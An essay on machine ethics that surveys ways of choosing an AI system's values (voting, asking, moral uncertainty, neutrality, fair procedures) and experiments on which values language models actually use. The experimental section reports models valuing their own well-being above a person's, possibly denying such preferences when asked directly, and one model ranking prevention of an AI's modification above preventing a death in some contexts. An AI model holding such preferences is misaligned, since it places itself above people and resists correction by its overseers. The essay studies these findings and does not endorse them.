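A driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers leaves out the people outside who breathe its fumes and the later generations who will live with the pollution. A designer who left out children under 15 would exclude about a quarter of the people now alive.

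People's views are hard to measure because they aren't consistent. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that follows her stated views on how she ought to drive will save fuel. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

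A designer could try to measure what people would think after careful reflection. Baum replies with the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded on reflection that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. This example will only worry someone who already thinks Benatar is mistaken. But a designer who rejects a way of measuring because she dislikes its results has made an ethical choice, which is what she hoped to avoid.

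### Nine ballots and two winners

Suppose nine residents of a care home vote on how its robot should answer upsetting questions. Under policy X, it always tells the truth. Under Y, it tells the truth to residents who have asked for it and soothes the rest, lying if necessary. Under Z, it soothes everyone.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
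| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so X wins with four votes to three for Y and two for Z. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and Y wins with 12 points to 8 for X and 7 for Z. Pairwise majority voting compares the policies two at a time, and Y wins again by beating X 5 to 4 and Z 7 to 2. X also loses to Z by 5 to 4. Plurality voting therefore picks a policy that five of the nine voters rank last.

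Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner. If the two residents who favour Z disliked compromise and put X second, X would beat Y by 6 to 3, Y would beat Z by 7 to 2, and Z would still beat X by 5 to 4. This cycle of majority preferences is called Condorcet's paradox.

The robot could break the circle by considering how strongly each resident feels, but it would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything. If one resident thinks lying is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same of causing distress, their views have infinite strength in opposite directions.

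The residents could also vote on the voting method. Suppose the four who favour X choose plurality, while the other five split three to two between the Borda count and pairwise voting. If the home counts these votes by plurality, plurality wins, even though five of the nine wanted a method that would pick Y. Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the three choices determine how it would do so. He compares this to women's suffrage, which men voted to grant.

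Baum allows that adding up people's views may reduce how far designers impose their own, but he thinks designers might do as well to choose a moral view themselves, since both approaches need similar justifications. This seems to undervalue the vote. A resident who loses under a method she regards as fair has less to complain about than one who has to live with the manufacturer's opinion. But the vote has to be honest. The chatbot Tay in effect let people vote as often as they liked, so a vocal minority shaped what it learned. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the systems that follow them.

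### Asking before acting

A system could ask someone when a hard case comes up, instead of counting votes in advance. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, model this with a problem called "Cake or Death", which they take from Stuart Armstrong. An agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake cakes for people or to kill them, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who always gives the correct answer.

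| Policy | Reward if baking is ethical | Reward if killing is ethical | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy in this model is to ask. The model treats the true ethical reward function as a hidden fact about the world, which the agent can learn about but not change. Armstrong had shown that an agent whose goal shifts as it learns may avoid information to keep an easier goal. The agent in this model gains nothing by staying ignorant, because learning doesn't change its goal.

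But the agent would kill three people if nobody were there to ask, because 1.5 is more than 0.5. It would also kill them if asking carried a penalty of more than 0.5. This happens because the zero in the second row sets no penalty for killing people when killing them is wrong. A designer could replace the zero with a huge penalty, but she would then have decided, without asking anyone, how bad it is to kill people wrongly.

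The penalty for asking also matters in the researchers' second example. A robot has to fetch an object from a burning room, and it doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The researchers value the long way round at 5.7 in either case. They value the short way, through the fire, at 6.5 if she cares more about the object and −11 if she cares more about the robot. Asking subtracts 0.5.

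Abel and colleagues say the robot should ask. But if it thinks the two cases are equally likely and doesn't discount later rewards, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than going the long way without asking. On these figures, it should ask only if it is between about 63 and 97 per cent sure that its owner cares more about the object. Whoever sets the penalty for asking therefore helps decide which questions the robot asks her.

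The researchers regard this sensitivity to harm as a safeguard. An agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical, because doing so would cause too much harm. That is reassuring only if somebody has already told the agent that the experiments are bad.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned policy is moral only incidentally. The agent asks because asking maximises its expected reward, which they think has little to do with whether a policy is morally right. They also find the model's moral theory very odd, since it allows that killing three people could be the best thing to do. The first objection seems hasty. The model's rewards are supposed to be moral, and an agent that doesn't know what is right can hardly do better than act on its expectations. But the method is not specific to morality, and an agent with different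 rewards would ask a gang leader which shop to rob for the same reason.

The assumption that the companion has perfect knowledge is a bigger problem. A real companion's answer shows only what that person believes, and another person may answer differently. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach an agent and how it should handle teachers who disagree. They suggest that one person could teach it and take responsibility for what it does, or that it could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The second suggestion brings back the questions of standing, measurement and aggregation.

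### Dividing belief among moral theories

A system might consult moral theories instead of people. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, such as combining several values, from social aggregation, which combines the views of several people. A developer who doesn't know which moral theory is true can give each one a credence (a degree of belief) and let them all influence the decision.

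Suppose a hospital's AI system has to decide whether to tell a patient's sister his diagnosis. It has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which telling her is worth +1, because she would worry less, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which telling her is worth −10, because the patient spoke in confidence. Saying nothing is worth 0 on both theories.

If the system follows the theory it believes most, it will tell her. If it maximises the expected score, it will stay silent, because telling her is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. The second approach is attractive because it seems reasonable to avoid a serious risk of doing something very wrong, just as a walker who is 60 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible should leave it alone.

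The answer depends on how the two theories' scores compare. Multiplying all the first theory's scores by ten doesn't change what it recommends, since telling her still scores higher than silence. But the expected score of telling her becomes 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, so the system now tells her. The verdict changes once the multiplier exceeds about 6.7. One theory measures relief from worry and the other measures breaches of confidence, and neither includes a way to convert between the two.

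Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, say that a credence-weighted sum works well if the theories share a scale, but that it is often unclear how to construct such a scale. A developer could rescale each theory so that its best option in this choice scores 1 and its worst scores 0. But when there are only two options and two theories, the theory with the higher credence then always wins, even though telling the sister is a grave wrong under the other theory.

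The system also needs a source for its credences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that someone who uses such a method still has to convince people whose credences differ. If the patient is almost certain that confidences are sacred, a system's credence of 0.4 gives him no reason to accept its decision.

### Counting regrets

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, describe a planner that doesn't add up different theories' scores. It uses hypothetical retrospection, an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggested judging a decision by imagining how we would look back on it from each of its possible outcomes. The method works roughly like this:

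1. Stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, choose the moral theories and rank them, with ties allowed.
2. The planner works out the possible outcomes of each plan and how probable they are.
3. For each outcome, it checks whether a theory would regret the plan. A theory objects if another plan could have led to an outcome it prefers, and if it also expected that plan to do better at the time of the decision. The planner ignores the objection if a higher-ranked theory prefers the original plan.
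4. It multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results for each plan.
5. It chooses the plan with the lowest total.

The second condition in step 3 keeps reasonable risks from being condemned in hindsight. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If the research fails, nobody has grounds for regret, because it was the better choice given the odds. If the company makes the beauty product, it has grounds to regret missing the chance to save lives.

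The researchers tested the planner on a case in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, can steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When a theory that counts only Hal's welfare ranked equally with one that counts only Carla's, the planner had Hal steal the insulin because he was in greater danger. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the total from 0.109 to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the planner had him wait at home without insulin. The stakeholders' ranking can therefore determine whether the planner takes any risk with Carla's life to save Hal's.

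In the hospital case, the planner avoids comparing scales by ignoring how much is at stake. If the two theories rank equally and each option has a certain outcome, telling the sister and staying silent each draw one objection, so the grave breach of confidence counts the same as the small relief from worry. If the stakeholders divided the second theory into one about privacy and another about trust, telling her would draw two objections and the planner would choose silence. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that they assume theories can combine moral worth with probabilities. They also recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, because they expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially.

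### Listing what matters

An adviser can avoid weighing the considerations by listing them and leaving the overall judgement to the user. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called Kaleido that does this, making only contributory judgements. Asked about lying to protect a friend's feelings, it might list honesty as a reason against the lie and the friend's well-being as a reason for it.

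The researchers had GPT-4 produce about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had described. Three annotators checked each item in a sample, and all three rated 91 per cent of the items as good. The researchers then trained Kaleido on this material. For each new situation, it generates 100 values, rights and duties, then removes those it scores as not relevant enough and any near-duplicates.

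This is more modest than giving a verdict, and it can help a user notice something she had missed. But deciding what is relevant is itself a moral judgement. Kaleido learned it by treating the considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation as relevant, and those from other situations as irrelevant. If GPT-4 had never mentioned animals in connection with dinner, Kaleido would probably have learned that they don't matter there.

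To see whose values the list represented, the researchers asked 613 annotators from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with each item and whether anything was missing. The answers showed no statistically significant differences between groups. This is some reassurance, but there may be differences the study didn't detect. People who have just read a plausible list may also find it hard to think of what it leaves out.

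Lists can also influence readers by their length. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed efficiency in favour, and listed safety, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws against. The last three are nearly the same consideration, and if the phrase means driving at the speed limit, none of them counts against it. A user who counted the entries would think the case against driving at that speed much stronger than it is.

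### Declining to take sides

A system could instead refuse to discuss what is right. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral between political viewpoints, even if it refuses. They reason that moderate views are a political position too, that neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. They add that no one can fully check whether a system is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to discover.

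Some of these reasons are better than others. Moderates have a position too, so a system can't become neutral by agreeing with them, but it could still keep quiet. Keeping quiet favours the stronger side only if speaking would have helped the weaker one. If a system declines to tell a voter which party to support, it may well help neither party. The point about tolerance is harder to answer, because someone who thinks one side's views are wicked will regard even-handedness as a moral mistake.

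Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of them apply to a single answer:

| Technique | What the system does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Usefulness and the user's control |
| Avoidance | Says something related without answering | Clarity and the user's control |
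| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all the reasonable viewpoints | Safety and clarity |
| Output transparency | Gives a biased answer and labels the bias | Safety and fairness |

If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a system can avoid the question by saying which ages schools serve. If it instead says that schools currently get 30 per cent, the user may take this as an endorsement. A refusal can also do harm, for example by preventing members of a minority from learning their rights. And a system that refuses only one side's questions is biased, even if each refusal looks neutral.

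Presenting every reasonable viewpoint seems more helpful, but someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues warn that giving weak views equal space can mislead people about how credible those views are.

A system that refuses to say whether abortion is wrong avoids ranking the two sides, but its developers still had to decide that it should stay silent on abortion and, presumably, not on slavery. In 1800, many legislators would have considered slavery an open question. Refusal is also less useful for a system that has to act, such as the program that assigned the hospital's last bed, than for one that only advises.

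### Whether a fair procedure avoids the question

Whichever method the developer uses, people will disagree about the choices behind it. She could try to settle those choices by a procedure that everyone regards as fair. Gabriel defends this approach as follows:

1. No moral theory that we can now point to is likely to capture the whole truth about morality.
2. Even if we found the true theory, we probably couldn't persuade everyone of it, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value.
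3. So designing AI around one theory would impose it on people who reject it, and with powerful technology this could lead to domination.
4. We should therefore look for a fair way of choosing principles for AI, not for the true moral theory.

Gabriel takes two of his proposals from the philosopher John Rawls. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because these rights promote welfare. The second is to ask what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society.

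Gabriel is cautious about how much consensus exists. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give little guidance on what goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness concerns only how a system decides or also who gains and loses from its decisions.

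*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection. Written principles still have to be applied to cases, and the paper argues that this requires a common measure of values and that no such measure exists. This goes too far, since a judge can choose between justice and mercy even if the two sentences open to her are incommensurable, though the written principle doesn't determine which one she should choose.

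A procedure can also be too narrow. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes giving people varied outputs from giving them authority over how a system frames problems, what categories it uses and how they can appeal. If the manufacturer wrote policies X, Y and Z, the care home's residents had no such authority. Perhaps most of them would have preferred the robot to fetch a nurse, but they couldn't vote for that.

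Fair procedures are valuable, but using one still means choosing a moral value. Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which is a moral claim. Someone who thinks that only believers or only experts should decide will reject it. He also says that AI may need built-in limits to prevent oppressive practices, even those that a society widely supports. He looks for those limits in principles with global support, but a global majority could support oppressive practices too.

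A defender can reply that fairness is a much smaller commitment than a complete moral theory. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that each of them should have a vote. This is a good reason to prefer a fair procedure to a developer's private opinion, but it depends on how many people value fairness, not on fairness being neutral.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) openly treats pluralism as a value. It argues that real conflicts between values should stay visible, so a system should not simply agree with whatever a user says about a contested question. A system that holds a different view should be able to maintain it under pressure. A developer who follows this advice can't leave every moral question to the user, because the system may need a view of its own.

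Even a fair vote does not settle the original question. Suppose the care home votes to adopt policy Y. A resident who thinks it is always wrong to lie to the sick can accept that she lost fairly and still think the robot does wrong each time it calms her neighbour with a lie.

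## What experiments show about the values language models use

Policy Y protects the care home's residents only if the robot actually uses it to choose its answers. If the robot runs on a language model, engineers can't confirm this by reading the program. Researchers have to find out by experiment which values the model uses, for example by recording its choices, varying the task or intervening on its internal activity.

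A model may represent a moral difference without using it, just as a proofreader can notice that a letter is cruel and still correct its commas as she would in a kind one. So an experiment showing that a model can tell cruel letters from kind ones doesn't establish whether cruelty affects anything else the model does. Models also change quickly, so a result may not hold for the models that have replaced the ones tested. The newest models in these experiments came out in the first half of 2026, and many are older.

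### Choices in everyday tasks

People's values can show in tasks that nobody describes as moral. Someone buying fruit may pay more to support a local farmer, and a teacher forming study groups may keep the strongest students together or spread them out. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) chose 30 such tasks for *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. In August and September 2024, they gave each task 100 times to each of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In September, 100 people in the United States did each task once.

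On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people, and on 27, models differed significantly from one another. Three-quarters of the people paid 11 per cent more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market than for one from a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. The people and GPT-4o often spread high-achieving students across study groups, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10 per cent in a restaurant, but people tipped nearly 20 per cent on average.

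The models put some considerations ahead of others without being asked to, as the behaviour claim predicts. It is less clear which considerations they favoured, because a model that buys the cheaper basket may give little weight to local farmers, or it may be following a sensible rule against spending a user's money without permission. The people were spending imaginary money, which makes generosity easy.

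A model can also differ statistically from people without disagreeing with them morally. If a model had bought from the farmers' market all 100 times, it would have made the majority's choice every time and still differed significantly from a group in which a quarter chose the chain store. A single model cannot both make the majority's choice every time and reproduce the spread of opinion.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

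Separate tasks can show what a model tends to choose in each case, but not whether its choices are consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that models' choices are consistent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

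The researchers then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers. Since models don't always give the same answer twice, the function has to allow for chance:

1. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x).
2. The model chooses x over y whenever the utility of x happens to be higher.
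3. So the probability of choosing x is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
4. The researchers find the averages and variances that best fit the observed choices, and check how well they predict choices that they left out.

For example, if x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

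The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in their preferences fell below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated the exchange rates at which language models value lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N lives, U(N) = a ln N + b. Because ln 1 is zero, the utility of one Japanese life equals b for Japan. Setting the American curve equal to that value and solving for N gives the number of American lives that count as much as one Japanese life. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the answer was roughly ten. The same method suggested that GPT-4o values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

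A ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life can come from a faint preference rather than contempt for Americans. Suppose the American curve has a slope a of only 0.1 and the combined variance of the two outcomes is 1. If the model chose one Japanese life over one American life 59 per cent of the time, the gap between their averages would be 0.23. Closing that gap would take ten American lives, because 0.1 × ln 10 is also 0.23. These numbers are invented, and GPT-4o's real curve may be steeper, but they show that an exchange rate means little without the slope. If a model hardly responds to the number of lives at stake, small biases will produce enormous ratios, and that weak response may then be a worse fault than the bias.

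Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple statistical predictors on models' internal activity. In larger models, these predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. When they asked open questions instead of forced choices, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

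There is good evidence that language models express consistent preferences, but it is less clear whose preferences they are. A model trained on millions of opinions might answer from a stable representation of what a helpful assistant, or a typical writer, would prefer. Its choices would then fit a utility function as well as they would if the preferences were its own.

### What a forced choice hides

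A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models that could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these two answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. In scenarios meant to reveal preferences through choices, the Llama models still usually chose A or B, while versions of Mistral-3-8B almost never did.

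The answer "Equal Preference" expresses indifference, while "Depends" leaves the options unranked. A forced choice replaces both answers with a ranking, so it can make preferences look complete when they are not.

It can also make them look more unified than they are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) introduces a strict test of whether a model has a single ranking and departs from it only through random errors. Suppose a model picks A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. If it has a single ranking and its errors affect all options alike, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, a model that picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

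Researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: judging which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In nearly every case, the models' choices were too inconsistent for random slips to explain. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order of the options separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

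This only partly refutes Mazeika and colleagues. Their utility function allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so preferences that fit it can fail the stricter test without forming a cycle. But it can't account for a real cycle like the one in GPT-OSS, because the outcome with the higher average utility should always be chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings. Each ranking is consistent, but they form a cycle when combined, as consistent voters can in Condorcet's paradox. To measure this, they estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 2 if two share it equally:

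| Who or what made the choices | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| People | 2.6 | Not tested |

These results suggest that a model may contain several systems of value, picked up from authors and annotators who disagreed. However, some of the rankings in the moral task may be different ways of guessing. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the five or so city rankings in OLMo presumably reflect different ways of guessing, not different values. The highest estimates are also uncertain, because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings. Still, the results are a reason to avoid averaging, since each user receives one answer, and the next user's answer may come from a different ranking.

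### The same choice in a different task

Developers usually check such findings by rewording the question, but users also change the task around it, for instance by asking for a news article that has to take a side. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the utility test, with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The models could reason before choosing.

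The broad order of the outcomes barely changed. The correlation between the rankings in different contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

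Some changes affected conclusions that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. So a more capable model may have a more coherent ranking within one context but still change that ranking in another.

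A separate test ranked countries by qualities such as beauty and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

The largest shifts in exchange rates deserve little weight. The researchers calculated each rate by dividing one utility by another, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. Dividing by a utility close to zero gives a huge and unstable result, so the median is more informative than the extremes.

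Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether these shifts are changes in the model's preferences or only in its estimate of what the user wants. A model that writes a school essay may choose arguments it predicts a teacher will reward, just as a speechwriter chooses arguments for her client that she wouldn't choose for herself. The distinction matters little to someone who relies on the essay, but it is the main question for someone who wants to know what the model values. Asking the model without any context doesn't settle it, because the bare question acts as a context too. The researchers found that it led models to reason in a formal, essay-like style.

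### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

If a model's preferences were real, it might work harder to bring about the outcomes it preferred. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices about saving lives in different groups and about political policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

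Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one that it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers made three other comparisons in the same way, to check that the panel could detect a difference in quality:

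| First version | Second version | Wins for the first, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Models did better work when flattered, but not when given the opportunity to save the lives they had preferred to save.

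This counts against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues whenever it can, but it does not show that the preferences have no influence. A good surgeon may care which charity will receive her fee and still operate equally carefully whichever it is. An assistant that saved its best work for causes it liked would be a worse assistant. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effect on task performance.

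However, models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training against specific harms may affect conduct in a way that the finer ranking of outcomes does not.

### Written principles under stress

Developers also write down the values they want a model to use, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These values can conflict. Suppose a document tells a model to be honest and to respect users' wishes, and a dying man asks for help with a cheerful letter telling his daughter that he is recovering. One model could write the letter and another could decline, even though both were following the document.

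*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. Some of the written principles meant to guide models contradicted each other, some could be read in several ways, and some were too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones. Violations of these principles were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Model families also differed systematically in which values they put first, even when their training objectives were similar.

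Disagreement between models can therefore be used to find weak points in a document with little effort. This method can't find all of them, because twelve models may agree on an answer that violates the document. Some gaps are also intentional, as when legislators leave questions to judges because they can't foresee every case.

When a developer's published values don't settle a case and the model still answers consistently, something else has determined which value takes priority, perhaps the training data or the habits of the people who rated its answers. The developer may not know how much each value counts. A judge who uses her discretion, by contrast, has to give reasons that others can challenge on appeal.

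### Learning the value or what came with it

A model that infers values from examples may infer the wrong ones. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them are family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values making informed decisions or that she likes family doctors, and the two conclusions lead to different recommendations when she needs a surgeon.

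Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built this ambiguity into a test. They paired moral or social values, such as justice and not harming others, with superficial features, such as formal or informal language. The test works like this:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. Each time, the user picks an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally.
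2. The researchers swap the features, so that one tool now avoids harm and writes informally, and the other is fair and writes formally.
3. The model predicts which of these the user will pick. The first answer follows the value and the second follows the style.

The nine models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the value only 30 per cent of the time. Each did so less often than chance, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33 per cent. Models followed tradition about half the time, but fidelity and self-improvement much less often.

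The effect is surprisingly large, but the test has no correct answer in the ordinary sense, because the user's choices fit both explanations perfectly. Each new example supports both equally, which is probably why 40 examples helped no more than 5. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value, and say that differences between models may be more useful than the raw figure.

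It would help to know how people do on the same test. In one check on the materials, people correctly predicted 91 per cent of a user's choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also identified the values accurately when the researchers told them which ones the options embodied. So the models seem to recognise a value once someone names it, but to have trouble inferring it from a pattern of choices.

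The test measures how well a model predicts a user's values, so a model could do badly on it and still apply its own criteria well. But a developer who trains a model on people's choices between answers faces the same ambiguity. If annotators preferred answers that were both honest and polite, the developer cannot tell from those choices alone which quality the model should give up when it can't keep both.

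### Moral distinctions inside the model

Some researchers look for moral values in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions or give moral answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four base models label moral statements as true or false without showing them any human labels. The method starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels, mostly keeping changes that make the labels easier to predict from one another. It also resolves contradictions along the way.

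The resulting labels matched people's at least 81 per cent of the time on a sample of everyday judgements from the data behind Delphi. On everyday morality in ETHICS, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 per cent when asked directly and 86 per cent with this method, while Mistral 7B rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The same two models reached only 60 per cent when judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. In another test, the models judged whether people of many nationalities, religions and other groups have various human rights. The method gave wrong answers 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.85 per cent for versions of the models trained as chatbots.

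So a base model seems to contain something close to people's distinction between right and wrong, which further training can bring out. But ETHICS was public before these models existed, so their training data may have included some of its examples and answers, which could explain part of the result. Even perfect labels would show only that a model represents the distinction, since a base model can write just as fluently for an immoral character as for a moral one.

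Researchers can test whether a representation affects behaviour by changing it and observing how the behaviour responds. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a model reads a text, its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. For care, for example, the researchers averaged these lists over scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a text's position along that direction is its score for care.

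These directions, which came from short scenarios, also picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern. This held in all seven base models, which suggests that the distinctions come from ordinary text. Further training strengthened some and weakened others. In some cases the separation was slight. The researchers report that every direction scored above 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50, when measured at whichever layer worked best.

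The interventions gave stronger evidence that the representations influence the model's answers, as well as being readable by an observer. Adding more of the direction for a moral concern to the model's activity raised its score for that concern on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was roughly proportional to the amount added or subtracted for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

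Yu and colleagues also take the five separate directions as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts rather than coming down entirely to harm. This seems premature, because stories about disobedient soldiers and stories about spoiled food differ in subject as well as in moral concern, so a model might separate them even if what they describe is wrong for the same reason. A model whose questionnaire score for care has gone up also may or may not treat a frightened patient better, since answering differently is not the same as acting differently.

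A moral criterion can also affect judgements where it doesn't belong. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In people's ratings, the correlation between morality and grammar was only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

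Moral content influenced the grammar ratings more than the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's and barely changed with the grammar, but its grammar ratings changed with the moral content. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. A teacher who used this model to mark English would penalise students for writing about crime. The closed models in the study, which only their developers can inspect, did not show this effect.

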